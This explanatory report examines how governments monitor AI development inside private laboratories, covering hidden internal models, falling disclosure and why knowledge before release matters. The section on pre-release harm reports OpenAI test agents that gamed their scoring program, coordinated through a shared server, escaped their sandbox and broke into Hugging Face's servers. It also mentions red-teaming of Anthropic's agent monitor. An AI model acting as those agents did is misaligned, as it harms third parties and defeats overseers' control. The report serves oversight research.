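# Government monitoring of AI development inside private laboratories

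## What happens inside an AI laboratory, and who in government watches it?

In government monitoring of AI development, public bodies regularly collect information about AI systems and how private companies build them. Some of this information is public, such as research papers, product launches and test scores. Other information exists only inside the companies, such as which model staff are currently using, how much computing a new model required, or how much a change in training method helped. The most capable systems come from a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People in the field call these firms laboratories or frontier developers, where "frontier" means at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

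### From first experiment to public release

Work on a new model begins with many small experiments. Researchers train miniature versions, change one thing at a time (the structure of the network, the mix of training text, or the rule that corrects the network after each error) and keep the changes that help. Language models improve fairly predictably as they get larger, so researchers can use a gain on a small model to estimate the gain on a large one, though these estimates are sometimes wrong. Outsiders see none of this work unless the researchers publish it, and publishing a method that works also helps competitors.

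The next stage is the large training run, which engineers call pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text and other data, and software adjusts it slightly after every error. A run of this kind occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure its size by its *compute*, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Analysts can find a data centre on satellite images and estimate its power supply, but they can't tell from this whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or running thousands of small experiments.

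Compute is also only part of what determines a model's capability. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods, data or code that gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and had trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. DeepMind had found a better way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the size of the network and the amount of training text. It published the finding, so other laboratories could copy it. If it had not, an outsider who only counted chips would not have detected the improvement.

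After pretraining, a model can reliably do little except continue text. In further training, called post-training, the laboratory gives it examples of good answers, rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, and sets it mathematics or programming problems whose results software can check. The laboratory can repeat this several times on the same base model. Each round may add a good deal of capability without another giant training run, and outsiders cannot see this work either.

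Staff often start using the model for their own work before the last round is over. A laboratory's use of a model it built is called *internal deployment*, whether or not people outside can use the model too. Engineers have the model write code, find bugs and run experiments for its successors. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the internal model is configured differently from the one customers get, has privileged access, and does high-stakes work. When a public model goes wrong, people notice and the company often fixes it, but nobody outside is in a position to notice when an internal model does.

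During this work, staff also test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether its safeguards hold. Outside organisations and government institutes sometimes test it too, usually under agreements the laboratory signs voluntarily. Most people learn the results on release day, from a document the laboratory writes itself, often called a "system card".

Many of the strongest models then go to a few selected customers or partners, normally under confidentiality terms, and news of them tends to get out at this stage. Public release comes last. Anyone can then pay to use the model, measure it and compare it with others. Independent researchers can establish fairly quickly what it does, how fast it runs and what it costs to use, but the training recipe stays inside the laboratory. The steps don't always follow this order, and a laboratory can also stop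 early and keep a useful model for its own staff.

### The public bodies

In the United States, the body closest to this work is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the background to this change, a September order from President Trump for federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

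NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. The list does not mention the pace of research inside American laboratories, although one item, the state of international competition, could perhaps be read broadly enough to include it.

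The centre helps to build tests such as DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The best model answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, and models mostly kept answering even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A test like this requires only access to a model and provides no information about how the laboratory made that model or about the one it is making now.

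CAISI is also weak at present. It has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leadership to report informally to one of its offices. According to the same story, the centre no longer publishes its research, and Congress began asking in August why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. However, NIST lists a draft guide under the centre's new name on how to evaluate how much AI systems help their users. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

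President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the US security agencies the larger formal role in deciding which models need attention. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their ability to attack or defend computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and the Treasury help design the process. A developer may ask for a decision while a model is still under development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. On paper, all of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

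A coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, now sits above these agencies. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported in October that the group's job is to align federal work on AI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

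Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release, and has run joint tests with CAISI. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises companies that supply general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains. In California, a 2025 state law requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

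### The 2021 proposal to measure AI

Most of these bodies did not exist when Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early and detailed case for watching AI continuously in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that companies deployed AI systems faster than governments could find out what the systems did, and that the usual remedy, a meeting of experts, was too slow and too occasional. AI policy had no regular data comparable to the inflation figures used in economic policy or the traffic counts used in road planning. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating measurements over time to make changes visible.

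Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure two broad things. One was the behaviour of systems already in use. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit, found that commercial image-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across gender and skin type. A 2019 NIST study evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems for the same kind of fault. Whittlestone and Clark took both as precedents and proposed turning such occasional audits into a constant stream of results.

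The other was the arrival of new capabilities. To track these, they suggested counting papers to see which subfields were attracting attention (computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of AI preprints in 2020) and following scores on shared tests such as ImageNet for images and SuperGLUE for language. Analysts could also use papers to find out how much compute a result had taken. Closer studies would then judge how mature the technology was in areas a government cared about, such as medical diagnosis or software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras.

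Nearly all of these sources are deliberately open. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark explain that governments would examine what is commercially available, with no more information than an ordinary customer could expect, and say they do not want "privileged access to internal IP". The method rested on their view that the important systems of the future would grow out of work that was already drawing attention and making progress, which a government could follow as it happened. They argued that the systems troubling governments in 2021 had likewise spent well over a decade in research and development.

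The paper goes beyond open sources in two places. Whittlestone and Clark suggested monitoring where large amounts of compute were in use, because private firms were building many of the large language models and compute roughly indicates what such a model can do. On security matters, they allowed that industry might share confidential information with government about emerging threats. They gave each idea a few sentences at most and proposed no mechanism for either.

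In 2021 it was reasonable for governments to rely on published research to monitor AI development. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, then its largest language model, gave the number of parameters, the sources of the training text and the compute. A civil servant could have learned much of what mattered from it. But in March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety.

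The omission is one of the main examples in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of government monitoring by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The study adopted Whittlestone and Clark's definitions and extended their argument. The institute accepted that a firm may have good reasons to withhold such details, such as keeping rivals from copying a model. But it objected that the firm alone then decides what to disclose, and that a government relying on what developers volunteer will get a skewed picture. It also had less faith in benchmarks. A score measures how well a system performed but not how it reached that result, and it can be inflated if test questions were in the training data.

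So the institute looked for information that only a government could obtain. It suggested requiring companies to make standardised disclosures, on compute for instance, and having them share commercially sensitive material, either voluntarily or by law. It also said the UK government should ask frontier laboratories for notice whenever they begin a large training run. Unlike a count of papers, this notice would give the government some information about work inside a laboratory, but not much. It would show that a large run had started, but not an improvement of the Chinchilla kind, later rounds of further training on the same base model, or anything the staff do with the resulting model.

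That last gap matters more than it did in 2023. Whittlestone and Clark could treat public deployment as the point when an AI system begins to have effects, with research papers as the early warning. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced future systems to be deployed first inside the companies developing them. A model can spend weeks or months there before release, speeding up work on the next one, while public benchmarks still cover only the previous generation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares this with two other industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. AI companies, by contrast, decide when to release information about the models they use internally.

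## How much of AI development is hidden from outsiders?

Outsiders miss more than the weeks or months before a release. A laboratory can keep secret a model, the methods that produced it, and the work the model does for its own staff, and these don't become public at the same time. Anyone may be able to pay for a model whose training methods are still secret. A laboratory can also use a model already on sale to write training data for the next one without telling anyone.

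*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Outsiders can learn little from a model's release about how much of this work is still hidden.

### Unreleased models

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that models in internal use may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), their shorter essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, says that laboratories delay release partly because they need time for safety tests and refinement. They also have a commercial reason to hold back a model that is good at research, because selling it would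 give rivals the same help. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its engineers could use.

The essay's main example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. OpenAI planned not to release the model for months. When the company released GPT-5 that August, it probably still had an unreleased model that was better at mathematics.

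Delays varied in other cases. OpenAI announced o3, its second "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), in December 2024 and released it four months later, so outsiders knew about it before its release. OpenAI was more secretive about two earlier models. It finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris for the research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris counts o1's ten months from November 2023, when a forerunner known as Q* already existed. Averaging these intervals would not mean much, because they start at different points: the end of pretraining for GPT-4, an early version for o1, and a public announcement for o3.

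*Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The figure appears in a single sentence, with no data or method, and the institute does not define what the figure measures. It could mean that internal models score as well as public ones will two months later, or that laboratories usually wait two months between finishing a model and releasing it.

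Shlegeris arrived at a similar number by asking a different question. He asked how many months ahead a crystal ball would have to show him his own future knowledge to be as valuable to him as a job inside a frontier laboratory. His median guess was 2.5 months, close to the median view of the laboratory staff he had asked. But he was valuing information useful for AI safety, including gossip and knowledge of how companies behave, and he was comparing insiders with himself, a well-connected researcher who often talks to them. A civil servant without those contacts would presumably need to see further ahead. The two estimates are compatible, but neither is a measurement, and they can't confirm each other.

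The lead also varies by subject. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it had used internally for between a month and six weeks before announcing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of several cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch also had scores for an early internal version, which was much weaker than the one the partners received. A model can change a good deal before outsiders see it, which makes it harder to say when the hidden period began.

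Observers disagree about whether the gap between laboratories' internal and public models is growing. Shlegeris thought in early 2026 that competition was shrinking it, because OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He expected the gap to grow if one company pulled clearly ahead with the help of its own AI systems, since it would then face less pressure to release anything. The America First Policy Institute thought the gap was probably widening already, because laboratories had begun to give their strongest models to selected cyber defenders before releasing them to the public.

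Mathematical results from late 2026 fit the institute's view somewhat better. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument. Two days later, six papers appeared in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar described in *OpenAI's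 four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Outsiders learned from these announcements that the models existed and that each could do at least one very hard task. It is difficult to estimate from this how many months ahead of public models they were. Laboratories choose which successes to announce, and unless outsiders know how much compute a laboratory used on a proof, they can't tell how a public model would have done with the same amount.

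Laboratories never release some models and release others only in a weaker form. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, is a version of its Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected it to become normal for a laboratory to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers, a technique called distillation. The large model would cost more to run, and selling it would let rivals distil it themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

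Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, had not released a model when the America First Policy Institute wrote about it in mid-2026. The institute concluded that the US government had no visibility into the company. Even at a better-known company, outsiders can learn by accident how many models exist internally. Acharya and Delaney recount that in July 2025 a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to Elon Musk's xAI.

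### The retreat from publication

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and anyone could build on it. By February 2024, according to Semafor, the leading firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Semafor attributed the change to the race to make money from AI after ChatGPT.

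In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had adopted stricter rules for vetting research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, it also became harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

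Developers also disclose less in the documents that accompany new models. In 2023, OpenAI was unusual in not disclosing GPT-4's size or how it was trained. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped giving parameter counts, dataset sizes, training time and training code for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). Of the 95 notable models that the index counted for 2025, 80 were released without training code and only four with open-source code, ComplexDiscovery reported. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is typical. It says that the company filters personal information out of its data and uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the models to reason before answering. These details identify only the general approach, which a competitor would already have known.

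Sometimes even the safety documents are late or missing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) criticized OpenAI for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1, and Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before information about its safety tests. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), used 34 indicators for what goes into a model (data, compute, methods), 30 for the model itself and its release, and 36 for what happens after release. The researchers contacted 23 companies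 and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, reports how AI companies scored out of 100 for transparency. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and the French company Mistral's by 37. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as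 size and architecture.

Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points. Scores had risen in 2024 partly because companies could, for the first time, earn points by putting new information in reports written for the index. But part of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that scored well overall, gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and withheld it in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

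The index has a bigger limitation for a government interested in work inside laboratories, because it scores companies on their flagship models, which people already know about. A few indicators do cover internal work, such as how a company divides compute among its teams and how much it spent on experiments as well as the final run. But a company could in principle score 100 while running a much stronger model internally.

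### What open models and departing staff give away

Secrecy at the leading laboratories matters less if other developers soon match their work in public. Several companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study. Shlegeris regards these as good evidence about how the closed laboratories train theirs. He also doubts that the leading companies have much "secret sauce", since open models perform nearly as well with less compute and worse data.

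The table shows how long the best open models take to match the best closed ones. The figures for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 tests. The others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the tests measure | Lag of open models | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
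| General capability | about 4 months | May 2026 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 2026 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2026 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (furniture assembly) | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The differences depend partly on what counts as catching up. For the May figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical samples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have lengthened the lag from four months to six. Open models also do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, so public benchmarks probably overstate their abilities.

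All these estimates compare only released models. If internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, the best open models would be around six months to a year behind what laboratories use themselves. This is a rough estimate, and it depends on the two-month figure, which is itself weak.

Developers of open models that perform nearly as well as closed ones may have trained them on the closed models' answers, so the gap in scores understates the gap in technique, as Shlegeris points out. Developers can also release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. Open-weight companies commonly don't disclose the mix of their training data, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

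Still, important methods do get out. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, described a repeating cycle in which one laboratory ships an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Reasoning models followed this cycle. OpenAI had a forerunner of o1 by November 2023, released o1 in September 2024, and kept quiet about how it worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable open model, R1, with a paper describing its method. Outsiders without inside contacts had waited about 14 months for a published method, and most of that time passed before o1 was released and anyone could study it.

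Rival laboratories often learn about a result before the public does. According to Shlegeris, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic understood the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. He adds that some laboratories are good at following rumours about their competitors, and that he has heard useful gossip about one company from friends at another.

People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the company Zeki Data that Nolan reported. In June Noam Shazeer, who helped to lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of him. Google has tried to slow such departures by requiring some senior DeepMind staff to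 spend up to a year on paid leave before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). But this knowledge passes between laboratories, and a government agency hears of it only if someone at the agency happens to know the people involved.

### Use inside the company

Matching a rival's model reveals very little about how the rival's staff use it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They can also continuously retrain a model and connect it to other systems, without the numbered versions that customers expect, so there may be no specific day when a new internal model appears.

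Outsiders know mostly what the companies have chosen to disclose. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues collected these statements and found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. The public generally doesn't know what share of a laboratory's computing goes to internal models, how long these models work without human direction, or how many of their changes to training software a human expert reviews.

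A few outsiders have seen more. Anthropic gave existing internal documents to METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and answered its questions for a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could have refused both exercises.

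Shlegeris considers this kind of knowledge more valuable for safety than secret algorithms. He would most like to know how companies train their models to behave and how staff react to signs of trouble, and he thinks outsiders learn little about either. This knowledge may also stay secret the longest. A hidden model usually becomes public within months, and a hidden method becomes less secret once a rival works it out, but a laboratory can use a model until retiring it without outsiders finding out what the model did.

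## Why would a government need to know before a model is released?

In January 2025 METR argued that testing AI models shortly before public release is not enough, because a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or the model can do things its developers never wanted. AI policy largely concentrates on pre-release testing, copying the way governments usually check products before they go on sale. Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials because the main danger is to the people who will use the product. METR pointed out that governments require strong security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology long before anyone has a product to sell.

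### Harm inside the company

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The file is worth stealing for as long as it exists, even if the company takes a public model offline or stops its own staff from using it. Testing before release does little to prevent theft. Companies also decide for themselves whether to report a break-in to the government. An intruder got into OpenAI in 2023, and executives told staff that April but did not tell the FBI, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which summarises a New York Times report. The executives believed the attacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they may have been right, but an intelligence agency could have judged that better.

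METR gives no real case of serious misuse by staff. It argues that staff have the opportunity, since a few employees can use versions of a model that refuse no requests, and nobody outside the laboratory is watching. There is now a well-documented case of models acting outside their limits.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied them with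 software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The table, based on that report, shows who knew what.

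| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training runs leave one another notes on the package server and use it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the network | On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
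| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion, which it announces on 16 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

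After 5 July OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the faults it had found and told the software's maker about them. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were working together.

A government could therefore have known about six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's agents were communicating and getting onto the internet. Whether a reporting duty would have produced that warning depends on when the reporting period began. California's law gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it is doubtful that this incident counted as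 one. If it had, a 15-day period starting in late May would have ended around 10 June, a month before the attack, but one starting on 5 July would have ended on 20 July, a week after the attack was over.

Officials could have compared reports from different companies, even if they understood an early one no better than OpenAI's own managers did. Anthropic and Meta said after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Each company had seen only its own cases. A body that received all of them might have noticed a pattern and warned the other companies.

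It is unclear when federal agencies learned of OpenAI's role. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says that it has investigated openly and that every major laboratory has the same problem.

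The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so in this respect the internal model had weaker protection than the public ones.

### Defences take time

A new capability can appear as soon as a training run ends, but people outside the laboratory may need months or years to protect themselves against it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person after another. They expect defence to keep pace with attack better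 in computing, where defenders can also work at the speed of AI.

Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers found weaknesses in part of the mathematics behind internet encryption. They told the US government, and the two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The statement names no algorithm and says the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public.

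The remedy already exists: post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that engineers developed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. But replacing encryption means changing software and equipment in many places. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now and have moved it up to the first half of 2027, so even two rich and well-informed companies need months.

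Only part of what the government did with its head start is public. It worked with the companies on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency's reasons were that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later if they learned to break the encryption, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure afterwards. By that reasoning, delay is harmful even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet.

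The public warning was also confusing. In its notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" after finding them "in recent months", but they are withholding the exact dates. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether officials had two weeks or half a year, or how much equipment agencies bought in the meantime that they will now have to replace.

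The government got this warning because two companies volunteered it, not through monitoring, so the case is limited evidence for monitoring. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately so that someone can fix them before attackers find out, and this was a very large example of the practice. The case does show that an unreleased model can produce knowledge that a government needs urgently. A less cooperative company, or one that had not thought to test its model on cryptography, would have given the government no advance warning.

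### If AI research speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring. They focus on acceleration through software alone, because a laboratory can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

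When AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the effect is like hiring more researchers. This larger workforce builds better or cheaper AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again in a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that do not exist yet, ones that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

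A larger workforce may not speed up progress, because discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between the two is called the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective workforce. If r is 2, that doubled workforce would then double software quality twice, and each round would be bigger than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth would continue at a steady rate, and if r is one half, each round would be smaller and growth would fade.

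In the equations, A is software quality, E is research effort, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). So growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

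Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and with these values each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Other research suggests that software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

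The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, not now, and the calculation leaves out several things that could slow progress. Chan and colleagues discuss four such frictions:

- **Diminishing returns.** The estimates of r already include these, but the estimates are loose. The 90 per cent ranges for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.
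- **Compute and data.** Researchers need compute to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, an explosion through software alone looks impossible. If small experiments remain informative, it does not. Data is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own checked attempts, than in biology, where feedback comes slowly from laboratories.
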